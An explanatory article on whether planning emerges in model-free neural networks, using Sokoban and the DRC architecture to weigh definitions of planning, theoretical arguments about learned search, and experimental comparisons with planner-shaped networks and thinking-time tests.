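# Whether planning emerges in AI systems, and the role of recurrence and thinking time

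## What counts as planning, and what is time to think?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by considering possible sequences of future actions and evaluating their predicted consequences. A route finder plans when it compares several routes across a city before giving the first turn. For decades, engineers built this ability by hand, writing programs that contained the rules of a game or a map of a territory, plus a procedure for trying out moves. Neural networks instead learn from examples or rewards, so a network trained only to win a game or to predict text might learn to plan because planning helps. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, how much the network's design has to support it, and what it means when a network does better after more computation.

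Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from 1981 in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until every box stands on a target. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square on, provided that the square behind it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once. Research levels usually have four boxes on a playable area of eight squares by eight, but a much smaller level already contains the difficulty:

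```
# # # # # #
# . B x . #
# . . A . #
# . . P . #
# . . y . #
# # # # # #
```

A and B are boxes, x and y are targets, P is the player, # is wall, and dots are empty floor. Either box may end on either target. Target x is directly above box A, and box B has one empty square to its left.

Moving up puts box A on target x at once, but it loses the level. A box against the top wall can slide along the wall but never leave it, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it down. Box B is already against that wall, which has only one target, so with A there too, the two boxes have one target between them and y stays empty for good. This is known in JSoko, a program for playing and solving Sokoban, as a bipartite deadlock, meaning that each box could still reach a target, but they cannot all do so at the same time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*,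 Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave their network 1 point for placing a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and subtracted 0.1 per step. Under these rules the push scores 0.9 immediately, but a player who then wanders about until the usual limit of 120 steps finishes on −11.

In the winning sequence, the player first walks around the box, going right, up, up and left to stand on x, then moves down twice, which pushes A onto y. The player then goes left twice and up twice to get behind B, and steps right to push B onto x. This takes eleven moves and scores 10.9 points.

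A reflex picks a move directly from the current board. The reflex "if a box stands between you and a free target, push" fails on this level. But a player with the reflex "never push a box against a wall that already has as many boxes as targets" avoids the trap without considering later moves, so one correct decision is weak evidence of planning.

A plan is a sequence of intended future actions. The eleven moves above are a plan whether the player worked them out or remembered them from yesterday. Search is more demanding because it requires generating several full or partial plans, evaluating them and selecting one. A player who searches would mentally follow the push up as far as the stuck boxes, follow the detour as far as the finish, and choose the detour. Taufeeque and colleagues separated the two ideas because earlier work had credited a Sokoban network with planning without defining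 it precisely. They ended up confident that their own network had a plan but doubtful that it searched. Look-ahead is a looser term for any computation about later steps that affects the present choice, and researchers count it in steps. A player who only notices that B would have nowhere to go has looked a push or two ahead without having a complete plan.

### Rival definitions

The older definition of planning concerns the procedure. It requires explicit deliberation with a model, meaning anything that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, clearly fits. Its designers gave it the rules and a hand-written search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the promising branches. MuZero, its successor, learns its own model but still runs a hand-written search over it.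 The definition is easy to apply because one can look in the code. It includes programs that plan badly because their models are bad, and it excludes any network in which nobody can identify a model, however far-sighted its play.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, thought this too narrow because it would rule out a network trained to copy a planner's decisions almost perfectly. They preferred to judge planning by behaviour, and named three things an agent that plans should do. It should generalise to new situations, because it can work out an answer on the spot where a simpler system would need to have learned the value of every possible position. It should learn from fairly little data, because the rules of chess, for example, are easier to learn than the value of every chess position. And it should benefit from extra thinking time, especially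 where mistakes are irreversible. Their own Sokoban network, which had no planner built into it, did all three to a considerable degree.

The perfect imitator may not pass these tests. If it needed millions of examples to copy the planner, it fails the data test. If it produces each move in one fixed burst of computation, it can't use extra time, so it fails the time test too. A conventional program that always searches exactly three moves deep also fails the time test, even though it is literally searching. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, raise the opposite worry about Sokoban, that a rich enough collection of learned rules of thumb might produce all the right behaviour without planning.

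Bush and colleagues therefore define planning by an agent's internal processes. An agent plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. The agent must predict consequences in some way, but it doesn't need an explicit model to do so. This definition is close to usage in neighbouring fields. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and the neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel describe it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, so it excludes a system that practised on simulated experience during training but now acts without forming or evaluating plans.

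On this third definition, whether the imitator plans depends on how it imitates. It plans if copying a planner across a huge range of positions forced it to learn something like the planner's procedure, but not if it learned a great many patterns that happen to give the same moves. So two networks could behave identically even though only one of them plans. That seems right for a question about how an ability arises, and it matches the meaning of planning given at the start. But the definition is hard to apply, because researchers have to look inside the network and guess what form a plan would take there, and a failed guess proves little. Bush and colleagues checked whether their agent stored "the action to take *n* steps from now" and found little trace of it. The agent's plan had a different format, a kind of map.

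### Looking inside a network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a set of numbers, called activations, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes the result on. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers to an output. Most of the arithmetic within a layer can be done in parallel, but each layer needs the previous layer's output before it can start. Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another to produce an output. Making layers wider adds computation without adding serial depth. Serial depth matters for planning because the result of one move determines which moves are possible next.

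Recurrence means feeding a network's internal state back into the same weights so that computation continues. The network of Guez and colleagues, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, does this in two ways at once. It has a stack of D layers, each of which keeps a memory laid out square for square like the board, and it runs the whole stack N times before every move. If s is the internal state, i the encoded picture of the board and f one run through the stack, then the state after time step t is

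s(t) = f( … f( f( s(t−1), i(t) ), i(t) ) … , i(t) ), with f applied N times.

The network runs its D layers N times per move, and s(t−1) carries over what the network had computed by the previous move. In the most studied version, D and N are both 3, so the network applies nine layers in sequence for each move.

Researchers call the DRC model-free. The term describes how people built and trained the system, and leaves open what its weights encode. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) defines model-based methods as those that combine learning with a model of the environment, either known in advance or learned. Model-free training uses reward alone, with no explicit, separate model. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model-free Sokoban network has weights that encode how each move changes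 a position. The network learned this part of a model of the game without anyone building it in.

The standard tool for finding such things is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and, if so, in which direction. In the small level above, the winning plan would show up as "down" on A's square, "down" on the square below it, and "right" on B's square. For each possible answer *k* (up, down, left, right or never), the probe has a list of weights w(k). It multiplies each weight by the matching activation in g, the activations at that square, and picks the answer with the highest total, w(k)·g. With 32 activations per square and five answers, the probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle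 by itself. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, where it did far worse.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it or that it amounts to a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could read many future outputs from the model's activations, even though the task needs no planning. Latent planning in language models happens in the activations and never appears in the text. The paper counts it only where the representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the words leading up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires that a future word be readable from the activations and that it influence the words before it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes models with up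 to 70 billion parameters that hold plan-like information at a line break without using it there.

Interventions test whether a network uses the information a probe finds. A researcher edits the activations and checks whether behaviour changes accordingly. The simplest edit reuses the probe's weights: to make the agent represent that a box will leave a square in direction *k*, one adds w(k) to the activations at that square. If adding the weights for "up" at A's square made a network abandon the detour and push A onto x, the probe would have found something the network acts on. If nothing changed, the probe might have detected a by-product that the network doesn't use, or the edit might have been badly aimed.

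### Five ways to get more time

In the Sokoban experiments, a thinking step is an extra round of computation on an unchanged board before the agent acts. Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it fifteen more runs through its three layers, or 45 more layers in sequence. Waiting would not help a network without recurrence, because it computes the same output from the same board every time.

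1. More layers. This raises serial depth, but the builder has to choose the number before training, and easy and hard inputs get the same amount. Extra layers usually bring extra weights too, so a deeper network may do better because it can store more.
2. Recurrence across time steps. The network carries its state from one moment to the next, so it can go on working at a problem while it waits or moves. Thinking steps exploit this. In an ordinary game the time has a price, since every step costs reward.
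3. Repeated passes through the same layers before any output. The DRC's N repeats are of this kind, and so are looped language models, which apply one block of layers several times to each token (a word or piece of a word). Here depth and storage come apart: a single DRC layer run nine times has the same number of weights as one run once.
4. Written reasoning that the model reads back, or chain of thought. Each token that a language model writes starts another forward pass. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer can have run some 80,000 layers in sequence. Between one pass and the next, though, the only thing that returns from the top of the stack to the bottom is the written token.
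5. External search around a network. A separate program, such as AlphaZero's tree search, calls the network again and again on positions that might arise and compares the results. More time means more positions. The network itself may do no more than give a quick opinion on each one.

All of these except the first let people use more computation on a system after training, which is called test-time compute. With external search, a gain from extra time is unsurprising because a programmer wrote the procedure that uses it. With recurrence, repeated passes or written reasoning, a gain means the network must have learned to use the time, though not necessarily by planning.

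### The two claims

One claim is that planning emerges from general training, without a built-in planning procedure or a structure designed for planning, once the task rewards foresight and the network has enough capacity. The other is that planning must be engineered, with designers supplying a model of the environment, a search procedure, or both.

Few systems have planning that is entirely built in or entirely learned. Bush and colleagues arrange game-playing agents by how much of the planning process people designed. AlphaZero's designers wrote both the model and the search, MuZero learns the model, and the more recent Thinker also learns how to search. Guez and colleagues describe another intermediate approach, in which the designer structures the network like a search tree or a simulation and training fills in the contents. The DRC has less planning structure built in than any of these.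 Guez and colleagues regard its components as weak biases common to networks for many kinds of tasks. A sceptic can answer that its memory matches the board square for square, which suits a game whose rules involve only neighbouring squares, and that repeated computation already provides much of what a planner needs.

The parts of planning may also arise separately. Training might produce a network that looks a few steps ahead without forming a full plan, or one that forms a full plan without comparing it with an alternative. Someone who accepts that the planning procedure emerges from training can still think that serial depth has to come from the designer, because training cannot let a network take more steps in sequence than its design allows.

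## Why might training produce a planner, and why might it not?

The main reason to expect planning to emerge is that a planner can be small. In a game with b possible moves at each turn, there are b^d sequences of d moves. The small Sokoban level above has b = 4 and a solution of d = 11 moves, so there are 4^11 = 4,194,304 sequences of that length. A program that tries them all takes a few dozen lines, and the same program works for d = 50. A table with a separate entry for every case grows exponentially with d. If training favours solutions that perform well in limited storage, it should favour the program over the table.

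In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) showed that a computer can't choose its moves by checking every possible game. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. A machine that checked a million games per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A dictionary with the correct move for every position would need about 10^43 entries. Shannon instead proposed searching only a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a rough formula based mostly on counting pieces. Two moves by each side lead to about 30^4, or 810,000, positions.

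Such dictionaries exist for the end of the game, when few pieces remain. One covers all 424 trillion legal positions with seven pieces in 18.4 terabytes, according to *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by the chess site Lichess. It uses only about a third of a bit per position, so large tables can compress very well. Even so, a partial table for eight pieces takes 63 tebibytes, according to Lichess's *Op1*.

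The program saves storage, but its running time grows as b^d. Searching the small Sokoban level to a depth of eleven takes about 5.6 million simulated moves, while a table needs one look-up. The table can also be much smaller than b^d, because many sequences lead to the same position. The small level has 16 open squares, so two boxes and a player can stand in only 1,680 arrangements, and a table with 1,680 entries would play it perfectly. An open eight-by-eight level with four boxes has about 38 million arrangements. A network trained on a single level could therefore rely on memory alone. A table covering all levels is impractical, because the right move depends on the layout of the walls, and if each of the 64 squares can be wall or floor, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 layouts.

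Some games need neither a large table nor a deep search. In Nim, players take matches from piles. A player can judge a position by writing the size of each pile in binary, one above the other. If every column has an even number of 1s, as with piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11), the player about to move will lose against perfect play. This short rule covers an unlimited number of positions. So the argument from size works only where no such shortcut exists, or where training is unlikely to find it.

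### When it pays to learn a search procedure

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) is an influential attempt to work out when to expect training to produce search. It uses the term mesa-optimiser for a learned algorithm that itself searches through options for one that scores well on some objective. A network that compares plans would be an example. The paper offers hypotheses, mostly about systems more advanced than those of its time, and reports no experiments.

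Its central argument is a toy model that measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Training supplies P bits in total, and the task has N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy. All P bits can go into tuning responses, or f(x) of them can go into building a procedure that contributes x bits of its own whenever it runs. Each version then gets

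(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Suppose P = 1,000, and a procedure that contributes 10 bits costs 400 to build. With 10 versions, pure tuning gives each version 100 bits, while building the procedure gives 60 + 10 = 70, so tuning wins. With 1,000 versions, tuning gives 1 bit and the procedure gives 10.6. In general the procedure wins when N is greater than f(x)/x, which is 40 here.

The argument assumes that every version needs a completely different policy, which is doubtful. "Never push a box into a corner that has no target" is good advice on every Sokoban level, so the model only has to learn that rule once. If 1,000 levels fall into 20 families, and the levels in each family can share rules of thumb, the effective N is 20 and tuning again works better than planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledges in a footnote that N is vague, since there are several ways to divide a task into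 versions.

Compression could favour search even without varied training data. In one very long maze, a route with 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits (1,250 bytes) to write out, while a program that finds a path through any maze takes a few hundred bytes, however long the maze is. Training on that maze alone might therefore produce a general maze-solver if training favoured shorter descriptions.

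It's less clear that real training favors short descriptions in this sense. Neural networks do tend to fit simple functions, but an algorithm with a short description as a program may need a long one as a network. A program contains a loop's instructions once, whereas a network without recurrence has to learn a separate copy of them for each iteration. According to the 2019 paper, recurrence should also help because it lets the network store intermediate results and compute for longer. A bigger network has room for a planner, but it also has room for more rules of thumb and less need to compress them.

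A penalty on computing time should discourage learned search, because it rewards working out answers during training rather than when the network runs. "Risks from Learned Optimization" even conjectures that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser. The Sokoban network was trained with a mild penalty of this kind. Waiting five steps loses it half a point, which is worthwhile if the wait raises its chance of finishing by about five percentage points.

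Built-in search also removes much of the benefit of learning to plan. AlphaZero's tree search already compares continuations, so its network gains less from learning to compare them itself. But the paper suggests that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. It also points to tasks that involve predicting people. Because people plan, a system that models them well may acquire machinery it can use for its own planning.

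### Simple rules, complicated choices

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) give an exact version of the argument from size in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They construct a world whose state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. One action deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the others left. The other action does the same and then adds 2^−H, which flips digit H. The reward is roughly the first digit, so a good player turns 0s into 1s about H steps before they reach the front. For each action, a graph of the next state against the current one has at most three straight pieces, but a graph of the best action has 2^(H+1) pieces, or 2,048 for H = 10. To earn even 92% of the best possible reward, a network of fixed depth needs a width that grows faster than any power of H. If the player instead plans k steps ahead with the simple rules and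 then uses learned values to judge the states it reaches, those values need 2^k times fewer pieces.

Random worlds can also have simple rules but a complex best policy. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 worlds whose rules had at most four pieces, and in 8.6% of them the best policy had more than 100 pieces. They also tested a world from a less random generator, whose best policy had 765 pieces. A model-free learner with 16,384 hidden neurons stayed well short of the best reward there, while three steps of planning with learned rules came close to it.

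However, the 2,048 pieces depend on how the network receives the state. The best policy is "flip if digit H+1 is 0", which would be trivial for a network that received the digits separately. Dong and colleagues also looked for realistic environments in which a sufficiently large network could not represent the required values, and found none. Their planner helped a simulated humanoid move but did little on simpler tasks.

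*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example in which predicting reward is much harder than acting well. The state is a row of bits, each action flips two of them, and the reward comes when all are 0. Predicting the next state is easy. But the reward is attainable only when the number of 1s is even, and circuits of fixed depth need exponential size to check that. A player can still act perfectly by flipping any two 1s until fewer than two remain. The difficulty of predicting reward therefore doesn't prove that acting well requires planning.

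Even when a network knows the rules of its world perfectly, working out the best action can still be hard. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs worlds whose rules fit in a small, shallow circuit but where choosing the best action is NP-complete. That makes the choice as hard as finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, a problem for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. In such a world, a network is unlikely to find either a shortcut or a planner that is both fast and always right.

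### Having a world model and using it

That gap matters for the main theorem in this area. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its world, whatever its design or training. A world model here is an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

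The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, which the agent observes completely and in which it can get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences: "repair the machine step by step, or find an engineer and raise the alarm". For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate each p with an error of at most

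√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 when n = 101 and about 0.0075 when n = 10,001.

The proof amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent's goal is to press it 100 times and get either at most k openings or more than k, and its first action must commit it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent picks the likelier one. If it bets on "more than k" for every k up to 69 and on "at most k" from 70 onwards, the probability must be about 0.7. Richens and colleagues also proved that no such method works on an agent that is only good at goals one step away, so the need for a world model comes from goals with several steps.

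They tested this in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that observe only part of their world. The theorem still requires agents to be general, which is a weakness. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no realistic agent knows every part of its world, and that success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. The original theorem doesn't cover the usual Sokoban network either, since a player can't undo a push against a wall and the network has only one goal.

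Richens and colleagues point out that even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent plans. An enormous table that lists the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the assumptions about the agent, and the same bets would extract the same probabilities from it. But each action would simply be looked up, without comparing alternatives, and the person who places the bets would do all the calculating.

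Similarly, a player on the small Sokoban level may know what each move does and still make the losing push because it scores a point. The theorem therefore supports only part of the case for emergence, which is that training on long and varied goals forces a network to acquire the information a planner needs. Whether the network also becomes a planner depends on whether a simpler method could make the same choices.

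### Why training might stop short

A network can apply many rules of thumb in a single forward pass, while a search has to work through positions that may never arise. This is a good argument against exhaustive search but a weaker one against planning, because rules of thumb also reduce the computation that planning needs. If they narrow 30 chess moves to three worth considering at each turn, looking two moves ahead for each side means examining 81 positions instead of 810,000. Training may be most likely to produce a mixture, with a little look-ahead where the rules give no clear answer.

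Training data may also be too easy to produce a planner. On the small level, foresight raises the final score by 21.9 points, from −11 to 10.9. If only one training level in 1,000 contains such a trap, foresight adds an average of about 0.02 points per level, less than the network would gain by shortening its routes by a quarter of a step. This assumes that the mix of levels stays the same and that the network keeps finding easier ways to improve. Once it plays the easy levels almost perfectly, most of the remaining gains come from the traps.

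A network may also have too few layers to follow a long chain of consequences before it must act. How much this limits planning depends on whether the task has a shortcut that avoids the chain and whether the network can keep computing after one pass.

The hardest argument to dismiss is that training may have no gradual route to a planner. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes small changes to the weights that each improve performance a little. According to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, it may never reach an algorithm that works only when most of its parts are in place. For example, a network that simulates future positions but can't evaluate them gains nothing from simulating them. Dong and colleagues found a similar problem with a network they structured as repeated planning steps. It could represent the right values but was hard to train, even in their toy world.

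This argument assumes that the parts of a planner are useless separately, but some are clearly useful alone. Predicting where a push will leave a box immediately helps a player avoid pushing it into a corner. Looking two steps ahead reveals traps that looking one step ahead misses. Training can produce a planner gradually if each added step earns some reward, but not if the task rewards only complete foresight.

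### Where the predictions differ

Someone who expects planning to emerge and someone who expects training to produce only rules of thumb should disagree about several things that researchers can measure:

- **Unfamiliar levels.** A planner should cope with new arrangements as long as the rules of the game stay the same. A collection of rules of thumb should fail in clusters, wherever a level contains a kind of trap that was missing from training.
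- **The training mix.** If the argument from size is right, planning should appear as the number of different levels grows, and disappear when researchers remove the levels that punish short-sightedness. If reachability is the obstacle, adding harder levels may not help unless some of them reward partial foresight.
- **Scale.** On the emergence view, larger networks with the same general training should look further ahead. If serial depth is the obstacle, wider networks should stop improving at some distance, and extra layers or recurrence should extend it.
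- **Internal activity.** A planner should represent the consequences of actions it hasn't taken, and editing those predictions should change its choice. Finding only an accurate model of the rules would leave the matter open.
- **Added search.** An external search procedure should help a network of rules of thumb a great deal on levels with traps. It should add much less to a network that already searches well, although a small gain could also mean that the levels were too easy to need search.

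## Can a network learn to plan with no planner built in?

In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained the DRC and six other networks on Sokoban. Three of the six had the outline of a planning algorithm built into their structure. If planning depends on that structure, those three should have performed best.

### Networks shaped like planners

Value iteration is a classic method for finding the best route when the rules are known. It gives every state s a value V(s) and improves all the values in rounds:

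V_new(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of R(s, a) + γ · V_old(s′)

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, R is the immediate reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the goal square in a maze always has value 1, every move has a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. After one round the squares next to the goal are worth 0.9, after two rounds the squares beyond them are worth 0.81, and so on outwards. A player who always steps to the most valuable neighbouring square takes the shortest route, but a square 20 steps from the goal has no value until the 20th round.

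Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) noticed in *Value Iteration Networks* that, on a map, each round of value iteration uses the same arithmetic as a layer of an image-recognition network. A convolution applies the same small set of weights around every square, and the layer then takes the maximum over actions. Their network repeats this layer a fixed number of times. It learns which squares carry a penalty and where each action leads, but the planning algorithm does not change during training.

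*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) introduced an agent with a learned simulator that predicts the next screen and reward. The agent simulates a short future starting with each available action. A second network summarises each simulated future, and a third combines the summaries with the real screen to choose a move. The agent solved 85% of Sokoban levels with five-step simulations and over 90% with 15-step simulations, while a standard network solved fewer than 60%. The predictions mattered, since the agent did far worse when Weber and colleagues replaced the simulator with one that just returned the current screen.

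*TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) built a search tree into the network. The network compresses the screen into a list of numbers, uses a learned function to predict the result of every action, and repeats the prediction step to a fixed depth. It then estimates how good the resulting states are and passes the estimates back up the tree. Sokoban has five actions if standing still counts, so a tree of depth three ends in 125 predicted states.

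### A network of ordinary parts

The DRC has no simulator, tree or value update. Each of its D layers is a ConvLSTM, which keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board and updates each of them as follows:

C_new = F · C_old + G · U
H = O · tanh(C_new)

C is the memory, U is a proposed new entry and H is the layer's output. F, G and O are gates between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the proposal to write and how much of the result to pass on. Tanh squeezes its input into the range −1 to 1. The layer computes U and the gates from the encoded board, its own previous output and the output of the layer below, using a three-by-three patch around each square. If the old entry is 0.8, F is 0.5, G is 1 and U is −0.4, the new entry is 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0. A layer can therefore keep, weaken or cancel an entry about a square.

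In DRC(3,3), the version with D = 3 and N = 3, the top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the start of each repeat. After the last repeat, a small network turns the result into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

Each layer passes information only one square further, so nine layers in sequence can just about carry it across a ten-by-ten board. Guez and colleagues also gave every layer a summary of the whole board. Removing the summary slowed early learning but did not change the final result.

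### The Sokoban results

Guez and colleagues trained the networks on 900,000 generated levels and tested them on new ones. The CNN in the table is a plain stack of convolutional layers, and the ResNet is a much larger stack with shortcuts around its layers. Neither carries memory between moves. Like the DRC, the flat LSTM has memory and repeats its computation, but its memory is a single list of numbers rather than a map.

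| Network | Weights | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 2.0 million | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 52.6 million | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | 2.1 million | 25% | 92% |
| Imagination-augmented agent | 7.8 million | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | 2.2 million | 5% | 74% |
| Tree network (ATreeC) | 3.3 million | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 0.06 million | 12% | 56% |

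All three networks with built-in planning structure did worse than the plain CNN. This is good evidence that a network doesn't need such structure to play Sokoban well, but weaker evidence that the structure is useless, because some of these networks were poorly suited to the puzzle. The value iteration network computes a single value for each square, which works in a maze, where the player's square is the whole state, but can't represent the position of every box in Sokoban. It also had only about 1/33 as many weights as the DRC. Guez and colleagues tried 102 combinations of settings for it, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain its result. The tree network looked at most three moves ahead and received the board flattened into a list.

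The imagination-augmented agent scored below its original result, which Guez and colleagues attribute to differences in training. They trained its simulator alongside the agent instead of beforehand, and used a fixed set of levels, which the agent partly overfitted. The best plain network that Weber and colleagues tested in 2017 reached 70% after a billion steps, but two years later a deeper one with a different training method reached 92%. Much of the apparent benefit of built-in imagination may therefore have come from comparing it with a weak baseline.

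Where the built-in algorithm fit the task, it helped at first. In 32-by-32 mazes, the value iteration network solved 80% after a million training steps, compared with 30% for the DRC and 3% for a CNN. After ten million steps, the DRC solved 99%, the value iteration network 97% and the CNN 90%.

Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018), in *Gated Path Planning Networks*, had found something similar more directly. They replaced the update in a value iteration network with an LSTM update, but kept the map and the repetition. On 15-by-15 mazes with four directions of movement, the share of starting points from which the network found a shortest path rose from 93.9% to 99.2%. With 10,000 training mazes instead of 25,000, the gain was larger, from 90.3% to 97.8%. They had expected the built-in algorithm to help most when data was scarce. It didn't, possibly in part because value iteration networks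 are hard to train and their results vary a lot between runs.

### New levels, more boxes and extra time

Guez and colleagues also applied their three behavioural tests. To test whether the network could learn from little data, they trained DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move, on only 10,000 levels. DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. DRC(1,1) has only 14% fewer weights, so the two have similar capacity to memorise levels, but DRC(1,1) does about a third of the computation. The result is consistent with DRC(3,3) having learned a procedure it could run on unfamiliar levels.

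Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large, varied set contains enough easy levels to help the network learn harder ones. If so, variety also provides the intermediate rewards that gradual training needs.

They also tested networks trained with four boxes on levels with up to seven. DRC(3,3)'s solve rate was 3.5 percentage points lower at seven boxes than at four, and DRC(1,1)'s was 18.5 points lower. In the 2017 experiments, the imagination-augmented agent's solve rate had dropped by 34 points, from 87% to 53%.

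To test whether thinking time helps, Guez and colleagues forced trained networks to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. They ran five networks on the same 5,000 levels of medium difficulty, and the idle steps raised the success rate by about 5%. A level counted as medium only if a DRC(1,1) whose memory they erased before every move had failed it ten times. Short bursts of computation therefore tend to fail on these levels, which leaves plenty of room for extra time to help. The gain shows that the DRC can keep doing useful computation while the board is unchanged, though a network might benefit from waiting for reasons other than planning.

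### Recurrence was not enough

The flat LSTM also carries its state from move to move and has slightly more weights than the DRC, but it solved only 74% of levels. When Guez and colleagues gave idle steps to a one-layer version, its performance did not improve. Evidently, a network can have time to compute without having learned to use it. However, besides lacking a map, the flat LSTM compressed the 3,200 numbers describing the board into 200 in its first layer, so some of its failures may reflect a poor representation of the puzzle.

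The DRC's internal repeats mattered less than its name suggests. Guez and colleagues compared three ways of arranging nine layers in sequence. A single layer run nine times, DRC(1,9), did worse than three layers run three times, DRC(3,3). Nine different layers run once, DRC(9,1), learned more slowly at first than DRC(3,3) but reached a similar score. When both were trained on medium levels instead, DRC(9,1) overtook DRC(3,3), by 94% to 91.5% after a billion steps. DRC(9,1) is still recurrent because it carries its memory between moves. Its advantage probably comes from having nine sets of layer weights instead of three, since both networks run nine layers in sequence.

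Bush and colleagues later gave both extreme versions five idle steps, which added 45 layers of sequential computation to each. DRC(9,1) solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels and DRC(1,9) only an additional 0.8%, so the same amount of extra sequential computation did not help them equally. These networks had trained for only 100 million steps, and longer training might change the figures.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of carrying memory between moves, because the ResNet and CNN also differ from the DRC in other ways. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer by comparing pairs of Sokoban networks with the same kind of layers and roughly the same computation per move. In each pair, only one network kept its state for the next move, and neither repeated its layers within a move.

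The networks that kept their state did better at every budget and stopped benefiting from extra layers after two to four. Networks that did not keep their state were still improving at 16 layers under the largest budget, but they scored lower. ConvLSTM layers may favour the recurrent networks, as Anokhin and colleagues acknowledge, but recurrent networks also needed fewer layers in a simpler design where the only difference was one feedback connection. Recurrence therefore helps a great deal in Sokoban, provided the rest of the network can use it.

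### Against a real search

Guez and colleagues also compared the DRC on their hardest levels with Levin tree search, which uses a network's move probabilities to decide which positions to examine first. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) introduced the method and proved a limit on how many positions it examines before finding a solution. Using DRC(1,1)'s probabilities, the search solved 94% of the hard levels in 10 hours, while DRC(9,1) by itself solved 80% in less than 48 minutes.

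The search took more than twelve times as long as DRC(9,1), but left only 6% of levels unsolved, compared with 20% for DRC(9,1). The levels were also chosen in a way that made the test harder for DRCs, since each was included only after a DRC(3,3) had failed it ten times. The search used the weaker DRC(1,1), so the result doesn't show how much search would add to DRC(9,1). Measuring that would better test whether DRC(9,1) already searches.

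### Is the grid a built-in advantage?

The sceptic objected that a board-shaped memory suits a game with local rules. The DRC also applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about pushes in one corner can be used anywhere on the board. A flat network may have to learn it again for each location. The DRC's design therefore arguably builds in part of a model of the game.

The objection holds for the flat LSTM and the tree network, which both lost the map at the start. It can't explain the DRC's lead over the CNN, the ResNet or the value iteration network, because they also use convolutions over the board. The value iteration network had a map, repeated computation and a planning algorithm, yet it came last. A map alone also doesn't give a network a way to form or compare plans. The experiments support the view that a map-shaped memory makes it much easier to learn a planning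 procedure for puzzles set on a map.

The advantage was less consistent outside such puzzles. DRC(3,3) clearly beat flat LSTMs on two of five Atari games and did about as well on the other three. Guez and colleagues did not compress the flat LSTMs' input this time, so the comparison was fairer than the one in Sokoban.

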